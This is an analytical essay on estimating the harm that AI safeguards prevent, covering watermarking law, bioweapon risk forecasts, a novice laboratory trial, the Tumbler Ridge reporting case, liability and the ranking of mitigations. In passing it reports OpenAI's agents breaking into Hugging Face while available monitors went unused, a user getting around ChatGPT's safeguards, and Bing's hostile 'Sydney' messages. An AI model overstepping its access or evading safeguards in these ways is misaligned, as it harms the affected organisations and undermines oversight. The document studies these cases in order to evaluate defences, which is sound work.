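Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are among the older systems, according to *2 december*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

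The duty doesn't cover source code, or tools that only help with standard editing. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The code doesn't require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. Signatories commit to providing a way to detect their marks, but access can be narrow at first, as with OpenAI's closed detector.

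Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also label it visibly. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a visible label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

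Fines for failing to mark content under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and the Act also covers American companies whose output reaches users in the EU, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Enforcement may be uneven. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator is assigned to supervise marking only until 31 December 2026. It then becomes part of a new authority, whose published instructions don't mention supervising the AI Act, Dagens PS reports.

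California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. It applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The Act's definition includes services that generate text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio, according to TechInformed. Lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the requirements by then.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires providers in California to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a picture, video or recording. A teacher in Los Angeles can therefore check a student's picture for free, but no such rule covers the student's essay. An essay written with ChatGPT probably has no watermark either, because OpenAI adds one by default only in the EU.

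## Estimating harm that did not happen

Although a teacher with access to a detector can count watermarked essays, nobody can count the epidemics that a weapons filter has prevented, because those epidemics never happened.

Averted harm is the difference between expected harm without a measure and expected harm with it:

$$A = E(H_0) - E(H_1)$$

Here $H_0$ is the harm without the measure, $H_1$ is the harm with it, and $E$ is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It averts five deaths a year on average, although in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would have died with or without it.

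Once a developer adopts a measure for everyone, nobody can observe $H_0$, the harm that would occur without it. Google avoided this problem by leaving its watermark out of some answers and comparing their ratings with those of watermarked answers. But a developer could not test a weapons filter by switching it off for half its users, because that could help someone build a weapon.

### What gets in the way

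Biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts them with cyberattacks, for which experts have decades of incident records. It puts the rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks at "effectively zero", so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

Several safeguards may protect against the same attack, so how much harm each one prevents depends on the others. Suppose 100 people try to make a weapon with an AI model's help. The developer's screening would stop 70 per cent of them, and checks by companies that sell DNA would independently stop 70 per cent. With both in place, nine people get through. Adding the developer's screening stops 70 more people if the DNA companies don't check, but only 21 more if they do.

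Attackers can also turn to another model or a textbook, so a safety measure averts only the harm they could not have caused with those substitutes.

Harm can also occur long after the conversation that contributed to it. Someone might learn a laboratory skill from a chatbot in 2026 and misuse it in 2031. If the developer kept its logs for only 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for customers of its Mythos models, it would have deleted the evidence years earlier.

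The developer usually has the only copy of the logs. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. More disclosure would help, but even the developer may not know what people did after it blocked them.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

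### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Because there is no record of attacks, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest such study on AI and biological weapons, which came out in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

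The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked them to suppose that AI had gained various abilities. If a model could match the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. The generalists gave similar answers.

The institute tested the value of safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25 per cent without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them. The safeguards would require developers of frontier models to keep the parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

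The difference is 0.85 percentage points a year. The epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would avert at least 850 deaths a year on average. They would also remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added.

Screening DNA orders places no burden on people who use AI but never buy DNA. Keeping every frontier model's parameters private, however, would be a major loss for people who run open-weight models on their own machines, including Hugging Face's investigators, who relied on one in July. The 0.4 per cent figure covers both kinds of safeguard together, so it doesn't show how much risk would remain if governments chose only DNA screening.

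*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a narrower risk, covering only attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try, the chance that the virus would spread, and the number of deaths that would result.

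In his main scenario, AI lets an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Both probabilities are very uncertain, and their 90 per cent ranges overlap, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it.

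Some of his inputs are almost impossible to check. He assumes that about three in every 100 million capable science graduates would attempt an attack each year, and that AI would double this share. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave slightly lower estimates, from 0.1 per cent rising to 0.6. Their agreement is reassuring but not fully independent, because they could see his model and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey.

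Some researchers now use AI models to simulate panels of experts. This makes estimates cheaper to produce, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that checking them against reality is still an unsolved problem. Human panels also disagree with one another, so there is no reliable human answer for a simulated panel to copy.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can test part of the chain by measuring how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the research non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks. They had equipment and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

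All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself. Building more dangerous viruses requires similar skills.

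Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point, and concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect on the full sequence.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

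After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the success rate by a quarter, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

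A filter can only remove the help that the model would have given, so these figures limit how much harm it could have averted. On the central estimate, removing all of that help would cut a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 30 per cent. At the top of the interval, the cut would be 62 per cent. If the true effect was zero, the filter would have stopped no novice who reached the laboratory.

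The trial left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and planning an attack, and AI might help more or less with those steps than with the ones tested. It also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The models tested are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 in 2026 led the company to block almost all biology requests at first. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

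### How forecasters revised their estimates

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to predict them: 30 forecasters with proven records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median prediction that 12 per cent of people without AI and 27 per cent of people with it would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the forecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent.

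Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the 77 re-estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

This change is small for such a surprising result, but it makes sense if novices' laboratory skills are only one of several obstacles. The panel also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI and 5 per cent of people without it succeeded. With that result, the median risk rose only to 0.7 per cent.

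The middle half of the panel's original estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the panel members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results. Some of the new agreement may be due to members moving towards the group.

The 0.3 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1.5 per cent from July 2025. Most participants in the earlier study thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was already close to 1.5 per cent, yet the later panel started from 0.3 per cent.

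The two panels had different members, and the later one may have taken into account safeguards that developers had already adopted. People may also react too strongly when asked in a survey to imagine one alarming change. If so, the estimate of 850 deaths averted a year is probably too high, because it also comes from a question of that kind.

### Ten quiet years

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would settle very little. At a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is

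$$(1 - 0.0125)^{10} \approx 0.88$$

At an annual risk of 0.4 per cent, the chance of ten years without an event is 0.96. Ten such years are therefore only 1.09 times as likely if the safeguards work as the experts expected than if they do nothing. Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities should end up 52 per cent confident in the safeguards. Using the other scenario's 1.5 per cent as the annual risk without safeguards, instead of 1.25 per cent, raises the factor only to 1.12.

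| Years without an epidemic | Chance at 1.25% a year | Chance at 0.4% a year | Factor in favour of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 96% | 1.09 |
| 50 | 53% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 28% | 67% | 2.4 |
| 270 | 3% | 34% | 10 |

It would take about 270 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the safeguards by a factor of ten, and the AI models, the safeguards and the attackers would all have changed long before then. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence than ten years without one. An epidemic is about three times as likely in any given year without effective safeguards, so someone who began with even odds that the safeguards work should drop to 24 per cent confidence. But the safeguards could still be working as well as the experts expected, since the experts put the yearly risk at 0.4 per cent even with effective safeguards. The outbreak might also have nothing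 to do with AI, because Parry and colleagues' definition includes accidental leaks from laboratories.

Counting more frequent events works much better. Suppose the police normally discover 20 attempts a year to make a biological weapon, and a safeguard is supposed to halve that number. Discovering ten in the first year would be about 21 times as likely with a working safeguard as without one, assuming attempts occur independently. That one year of data would be stronger evidence that the safeguard works than two centuries without an epidemic.

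The comparison holds only if the police look equally hard every year and nothing else reduces the number of attempts. The attempts they discover may also come mostly from incompetent people who would never have caused an epidemic. These problems are manageable for frequent harms, such as junk security reports, but attempts involving biological weapons may be too rare to compare between years.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

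After harm happens, people can be too confident that someone could have prevented it. According to the police, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed six people at a nearby school, five of them children, before killing herself.

The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI had identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities". An automated system had flagged descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites anonymous sources from the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

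OpenAI said it reported users to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it did not report more people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Later reporting on the attacker's chats suggested that she had learned to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the Canadian government's reaction.

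The employees who read the June messages didn't know the outcome, which now makes the messages look like an obvious warning. They had to judge them alongside messages from everyone else the system had flagged, presumably including novelists, gamers and people in distress who would never hurt anyone. Some employees wanted to call the police, which suggests that this account stood out even then but doesn't show how many others stood out just as much.

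The effect a report would have had is also uncertain. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A report from OpenAI might have been the extra evidence that led them to do more. They might equally have visited once more in June, eight months before the attack, found no immediate danger and left.

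### Whom a lower threshold would expose

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it flags for violence or reports to the police, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and ten of them will carry out a serious attack in the next year. A strict reporting rule catches three of the ten and wrongly reports one in every 500,000 other users. A looser rule catches eight and wrongly reports one in every 20,000.

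The share of reported people who are really dangerous is

$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of users who will carry out an attack, $s$ is the share of attackers whom the rule catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless users whom it reports by mistake.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 3 | 8 |
| Harmless users reported | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share of reported users who are dangerous | 1.5% | 0.16% |

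The looser rule wrongly reports only 0.005 per cent of harmless users, but attackers are so rare that more than 99.8 per cent of the people it reports are harmless. Compared with the strict rule, it reports 4,800 more harmless people to the police and identifies five more attackers.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a report prevents an attack. Suppose each attacker would kill four people, a prevented death is worth 10 million dollars, and each mistaken report costs 2,000 dollars in distress and police time. The extra mistakes then cost 9.6 million dollars. The looser rule is worthwhile if reports stop at least 5 per cent of the additional attackers. At 20 per cent it would save four lives a year, and at 1 per cent it would do more harm than good.

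The best argument for a looser rule is that the police may know things the developer doesn't. A violent story from an unknown user means little, but it means more if officers have already taken guns from that user's home. A developer that waits until the chats alone prove imminent danger will miss cases where the chats and the police file together would have been convincing.

However, the cost of mistakes falls on a few people, and for some of them it can be far more than 2,000 dollars. Spread over 100 million users, 9.6 million dollars a year is less than ten cents each, so the rule easily qualifies as "no cost" if that means a negligible average cost. The 4,800 people who come to the attention of the police would disagree, especially anyone with a mental illness who meets armed officers at the door. Other users may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, or switch to one that doesn't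 report them, and both developers and police would then learn less.

A specialist police unit could check each report against its records before sending anyone to a user's home. If the check cleared 95 per cent of the harmless users in the example, police would visit about 250 of them instead of all 5,000. All 5,000 would still lose some privacy, and the unit would miss attackers with no police record.

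### What a court needs to know

A court awarding damages has to decide what caused a particular harm. It can't base the award on the average harm averted across many possible worlds. In a negligence case in most common-law countries, the person suing must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and failed to do so. They must also show a more than 50 per cent chance that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken care.

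Suppose that reporting an account would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing an attack that killed eight people. The report would have prevented 2.4 deaths on average, but the families would generally lose in court because the attack would probably have happened anyway. If the chance had been 60 per cent, they could recover their full losses. A developer may therefore never pay damages for failures that each had a 30 per cent chance of making the difference, although together those failures lead to many deaths.

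Statistical evidence can run into the same limit. If AI makes success $R$ times as likely, the chance that a successful attacker would have failed without it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

provided that AI never makes anyone less likely to succeed. This passes 50 per cent only when $R$ exceeds 2, and some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk in cases about drugs and chemicals. The laboratory trial's central estimate of 1.42 gives 30 per cent, and the upper end of its interval gives 62. Evidence about the individual case would be much stronger, for instance chat logs showing that an attacker followed a model's instructions to correct a mistake. The people suing can ask a court to make the developer hand over such logs if it still has them.

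Such claims are harder to win when a third person committed the crime, because courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's violence. One exception is the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company doesn't have a therapist's training or relationship with a patient, but it may have read the same kind of confession. OpenAI's statement that it saw no credible or imminent planning, and whatever its employees wrote to one another in June 2025, are therefore likely to matter in British Columbia's case.

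### Strict and shared liability

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that its system caused the harm, which is the hardest part of many AI cases. The main advantage of strict liability is that a developer can't escape payment by showing that it followed industry custom, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that nobody else uses yet.

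The size of that incentive depends on how often victims can prove their case. A safeguard saves the developer money if

$$c < qA$$

where $c$ is its cost, $A$ is the harm it averts in dollars, and $q$ is the share of that harm for which victims manage to collect damages. In an earlier example, a safeguard cost a developer a million dollars a year and saved third parties 20 million. If victims collect for one-tenth of the harm, the safeguard saves the developer 2 million dollars in damages and is worth adopting. If they collect for one-fiftieth, it saves only 400,000 and the developer is better off without it. Courts could make up the difference by raising damages in the cases that victims do win, but they would need a reasonable estimate of $q$.

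Better records would raise $q$. A law could require developers to keep logs for longer, or let courts presume that the system caused the harm when a developer has deleted logs it should have kept. But longer storage reduces every user's privacy, including that of the vast majority whose conversations will never matter to a court.

An attacker may also have used several companies' models, leaving no way to tell which one made the difference. The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Women had developed cancer after their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, and could no longer prove which company had made it. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

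Shared liability of this kind compensates victims but weakens the incentive to be careful. If a developer with a fifth of the market averts $10 million of harm, its payments fall by only $2 million, and its competitors save the other $8 million. Dividing damages by how much risk each model added would be fairer, but courts would then need estimates of that risk, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200. Another option is to let victims collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. The richest developers would then have a strong reason to press the others for better safeguards, but they might have to pay for harm caused by a careless competitor that had gone bankrupt.

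Liability also works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. At 10 million dollars a death, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost a trillion dollars. If a claim that large would bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the epidemic kills 100,000 people or a million. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay some of the cost in advance, and an insurer could charge less for a model with better safeguards. But the insurer would have to set its prices without a record of past attacks.

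Ordinary liability could cost users little. If a developer paid 50 million dollars a year in damages or premiums and served 500 billion requests, passing on the whole amount would add 0.01 cents to each request. Users could lose much more from how a developer tries to avoid lawsuits. If it must pay damages for every attacker it fails to report but none for reporting harmless people, its cheapest policy is to report every flagged account to the police. A law could counter this by protecting developers from lawsuits over missed attackers when they have followed a published reporting threshold, and by making them liable for reports that fall clearly below it.

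## Finding and ranking measures when the evidence is thin

An AI developer choosing safeguards must first think of the possible measures and then decide which to adopt, usually with little data on how well any of them works. An insurer pricing those safeguards without a record of past attacks has much the same problem.

### Where candidate measures come from

The most concrete measures come from past incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company knew which barriers had failed and could rebuild them. But a list drawn only from incidents would include few measures against harms that have never happened, such as an engineered epidemic.

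For harms like that, developers use threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone could cause the harm. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, use them both to choose safeguards and to look for ways around those safeguards, according to its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The report sorts safeguards into five types: limiting what a model can do, training it to behave well, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. Filtering training data belongs to the first type and weapons classifiers to the third. Project Glasswing combines the last two.

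A threat model can also show where a measure would burden users least. If an attacker must succeed at several independent steps, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A government could therefore reduce the risk as much by screening DNA orders as by using an AI filter that also blocks biology students, if each measure halves the chance of success at its step.

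Outsiders rarely see these threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios, and no developer had published the probabilities or severity scores it would need to rank its risks. Most didn't explain why they monitored some dangers and not others.

Companies that build products on AI models seem to decide more informally. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of AI agents. Many considered whether a ready-made fix existed and whether adding it would disrupt their work. They tended to give a risk lower priority when the fix looked easy. One developer ranked leaks of company data near the top because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

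That makes sense if the developers were going to make the easy fixes anyway. But an easy fix can stay undone because everybody assumes it is being handled. OpenAI, for instance, already had monitors that it wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Asking experts

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, collected 27 measures from earlier publications and asked 76 experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each would reduce risks in their field. Experts could instead mark a measure as not feasible. They also chose the combination of measures they would prefer.

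Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts in each of four risk areas agreed that these would work. All three mainly produce information, so they affect users little beyond a possible delay. But they prevent harm only if somebody acts on that information, and OpenAI missed several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

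The ratings are probably too high, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume each measure was mandatory and well executed. A quarter of the people they invited took part, and only six of the 76 participants worked in industry, where people are most likely to know what it takes to build and maintain a safeguard.

The survey's main limitation is that it collected experts' opinions and did not test whether the measures work. Experts can be badly wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial with novices.

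A more recent survey had a different result for audits. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a study that the research organisation RAND ran in early 2025, in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They rated mandatory audits among the least promising, along with mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

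The two groups of experts may disagree less than it seems. Uuk and colleagues' experts could assume that audits were compulsory and done well. RAND's experts had to consider whether that was likely in the United States, and they grew more sceptical as the survey went on. Both groups favoured disclosure.

The largest of the recent surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered risks rather than individual measures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts first assumed that companies and governments would carry on as usual, then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average answer fell from 21 to 12 per cent. For the risk that competition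 leads developers to release unsafe systems, it fell from about 17 to 7 per cent.

These experts evidently expect a lot from affordable measures, but their answers don't show which ones. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the efforts briefly and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Lists by people who watch the developers

Another source of measures is recommendations from people who follow AI companies closely. In October 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks developers' safety practices, published *What AI companies should do*. He asks developers to protect their models from theft, monitor them for signs of scheming, show their risk assessments to outside auditors and share safety research with competitors. He also wants them to let staff discuss risks publicly and to say how bad the worst plausible outcome could be.

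Letting staff speak has no downside for users. At the other extreme, Stein-Perlman wants developers to be able to switch on security strong enough to resist the best-funded state hackers, within about three months if they need it. He suggests reasonable upper limits of 10 billion dollars for setup, another 10 billion a year, and a 75 per cent slowdown in research. He believes the safety gained from the actions on his list is worth the loss in competitiveness, but he calls them rough ideas and mostly doesn't justify them.

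Readers of the list disagreed about how burdensome even the modest items would be. One commenter thought that channels for whistleblowers and reports to the government would be easy to maintain. Another replied that strong whistleblowing rules could leak company secrets and that public discussion of risks could hurt a company's reputation, but neither commenter had figures. Such a list is a good way to find measures that nobody has surveyed or tested, but its order of priority is one person's judgement.

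### Ranking by cost, and what climate policy learned

The obvious way to rank measures is to divide the harm each one averts by its cost and start with the highest ratio. Climate analysts have done something similar for decades with marginal abatement cost curves. These charts show each measure as a block whose width is the emissions it could prevent and whose height is the cost per tonne. The cheapest measures are on the left, and many charts have put home insulation and efficient lighting below zero because they seemed to save more money than they cost.

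Many people hadn't adopted these measures even though, according to the charts, they would pay for themselves. Some people lacked information or cash, and some landlords would have had to pay for insulation that cut only their tenants' bills. But the charts also tended to leave out things like the owner's time and the disruption, and real savings often fell short of what engineers had predicted.

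Suppose insulating a loft costs 1,000 dollars and should save 1,500 dollars of fuel and 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide over its lifetime. The chart shows a cost of minus 50 dollars a tonne. If clearing the loft takes 300 dollars' worth of the owner's time and the insulation saves only 60 per cent of the predicted fuel, the owner loses 400 dollars to prevent 6 tonnes, so the true cost is about 67 dollars a tonne.

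AI safeguards have hidden costs of the same kind. By the earlier estimates, false refusals account for more than nine-tenths of what Anthropic's current weapons classifiers cost the average user. A developer that counted only computation would miss the false refusals, and could also overlook its engineers' time.

The ratio of benefit to cost becomes unreliable when the cost is close to zero. If a measure prevents 10 dollars of harm and costs one cent, its ratio is 1,000. If the cost turns out to be ten cents, the ratio falls to 100, although the measure is almost as worthwhile as before.

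Ranking measures by cost per unit of harm averted can put them in the wrong order when they save money. Suppose two measures each save users 100 dollars, but one averts one unit of harm and the other averts two. Their costs per unit are minus 100 and minus 50 dollars, so the less useful measure ranks first. For nearly free measures, it is safer to put a dollar value on the averted harm, subtract the cost and compare the results.

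### Two uncertain measures at the same price

Even when costs are known, the ranking of measures can depend on how one treats uncertainty about their benefits. Suppose measure A averts between 1 and 3 units of harm, measure B averts between 0.1 and 20, and both cost the same. The table compares them in several ways. "Skewed towards low values" means that B's benefit is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, with A's range skewed in the same way.

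| Basis for comparison | Measure A | Measure B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 0.1 | A |
| Average, if all values in the range are equally likely | 2 | 10.05 | B |
| Average, if skewed towards low values | 1.8 | 3.8 | B |
| Median, if skewed towards low values | 1.7 | 1.4 | A |

Someone who wants to prevent as much harm as possible over many such decisions should use the average, since B's occasional large successes make up for its failures. A is the better choice for someone who must guarantee a minimum of protection.

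A cautious person could still prefer B if they mainly want to avoid missing a large benefit. They would lose at most 2.9 units compared with A if B failed, but could miss out on 19 units by choosing A when B would have worked.

The average for B depends heavily on the top of its range, which usually has the least evidence behind it. If B averts either 20 units or 0.1, it beats A's average of 2 only when the chance of 20 is at least about 10 per cent. An advocate of B can therefore put B ahead of A by raising a guess from 5 per cent to 15. That change is easy to defend, because experts' forecasts of a human-caused epidemic varied far more widely.

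If both measures require almost no resources, a developer can adopt both, and the order matters only if they need the same engineers.

### When a trial is worth its price

A trial of B helps only if the result could change somebody's decision. Its value, in units of harm, is

$$V = E[\max(A,B)] - \max(E[A],E[B])$$

The first term is the average harm averted by someone who learns which measure is better before choosing. The second is the average harm they would avert by choosing now. For simplicity, suppose A always averts 2 units and B averts either 20 or 0.1.

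| Chance that B averts 20 units | Best choice without a trial | Value of a perfect trial (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 0.18 |
| 5% | A | 0.90 |
| 10% | B, narrowly | 1.71 |
| 50% | B | 0.95 |
| 90% | B | 0.19 |

If preventing a unit of harm is worth a million dollars, a trial that costs 500,000 dollars is worthwhile in the three middle rows. It is worth most when the choice is closest. In the first and last rows, the developer should choose without a trial.

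Real trials are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value, sometimes to zero. Suppose B has a 50 per cent chance of working and the trial is right 80 per cent of the time. After a bad result, B still has a 20 per cent chance of working and would avert about 4 units on average, twice as much as A. The developer would choose B whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay for the trial. If B started with a 10 per cent chance, the same trial would be worth about one unit.

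These values are for one developer making one decision. If ten developers face the same choice and the results are public, the trial is worth up to ten times as much, but a single developer that pays for it gets only its own share of the benefit. This is a good reason for governments or charities to fund trials. Having to wait for the result is also a drawback, though the developer can use A in the meantime.

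### Harmful users who go elsewhere

Any ranking of this kind assumes that the measure lowers total harm. A safeguard may instead send harmful users to a model without one, which is known as displacement. As a share of the harm the guarded model would otherwise have enabled, the harm averted is

$$b(1 - mr)$$

where $b$ is the share of harmful users whom the safeguard blocks, $m$ is the share of those who move to another model, and $r$ is how much harm they do there compared with what they would have done with the first model.

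Suppose 100 people seek harmful help and the safeguard blocks 90. If 54 of those blocked (60 per cent) move to a model that is half as useful to them, the safeguard averts 63 per cent of the harm instead of 90. If all 90 move to an equally good model, it averts none. The safeguard could increase harm if the other model is more dangerous, for instance because nobody keeps logs or bans accounts. If 90 per cent of those blocked move ($m = 0.9$) to a model that leads to 1.2 times as much harm per person ($r = 1.2$), total harm rises by about 7 per cent.

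Nobody appears to have published a measurement of $m$ for AI models. The Grok episode suggests that $m$ can be well below 1 for casual misuse, which depends heavily on convenience. A person planning an attack for months would presumably switch despite the inconvenience.

The value of $r$ also changes. It is lowest while a model is far ahead of its rivals and rises as open-weight models catch up, so a filter prevents less harm as the model ages.

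### The dangerous valley

A safeguard can also raise total harm by making a dangerous system safe enough to release. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a system that is likely to ruin the company. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the developer may expect to gain from releasing it even though society as a whole should still expect to lose, because other people would bear most of the harm.

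Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster after release. The valley is the range

$$\frac{G}{H} < p < \frac{g}{h}$$

where $G$ is the total benefit of release to everyone, $H$ is the total harm from a disaster, and $g$ and $h$ are the developer's own shares of each. Suppose release is worth 300 million dollars in total, of which the developer gets 100 million. A disaster would cost 20 billion dollars, of which the developer would pay 1 billion. The developer releases the system if $p$ is below 10 per cent, but society benefits only if $p$ is below 1.5 per cent.

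| Chance of disaster | Developer's decision | Expected harm | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | no release | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | release | 1 billion dollars | loss of 700 million |
| 1% | release | 200 million dollars | gain of 100 million |

In this example, a safeguard that cuts the risk from 15 to 5 per cent makes society worse off, even if it is free, while one that cuts the risk to 1 per cent makes society better off. A safeguard can also backfire more gradually with a product already on sale. If it halves the harm per request but use triples as a result, total harm rises by half.

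Guest and colleagues also worry about a false sense of security. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which drew wide attention for its hostile messages in early 2023. Microsoft could probably have made it behave better with existing techniques. But Guest and colleagues suggest the failure may have been good for the world, because it alerted people to the problem without doing much harm, and those techniques might not have worked on more capable models.

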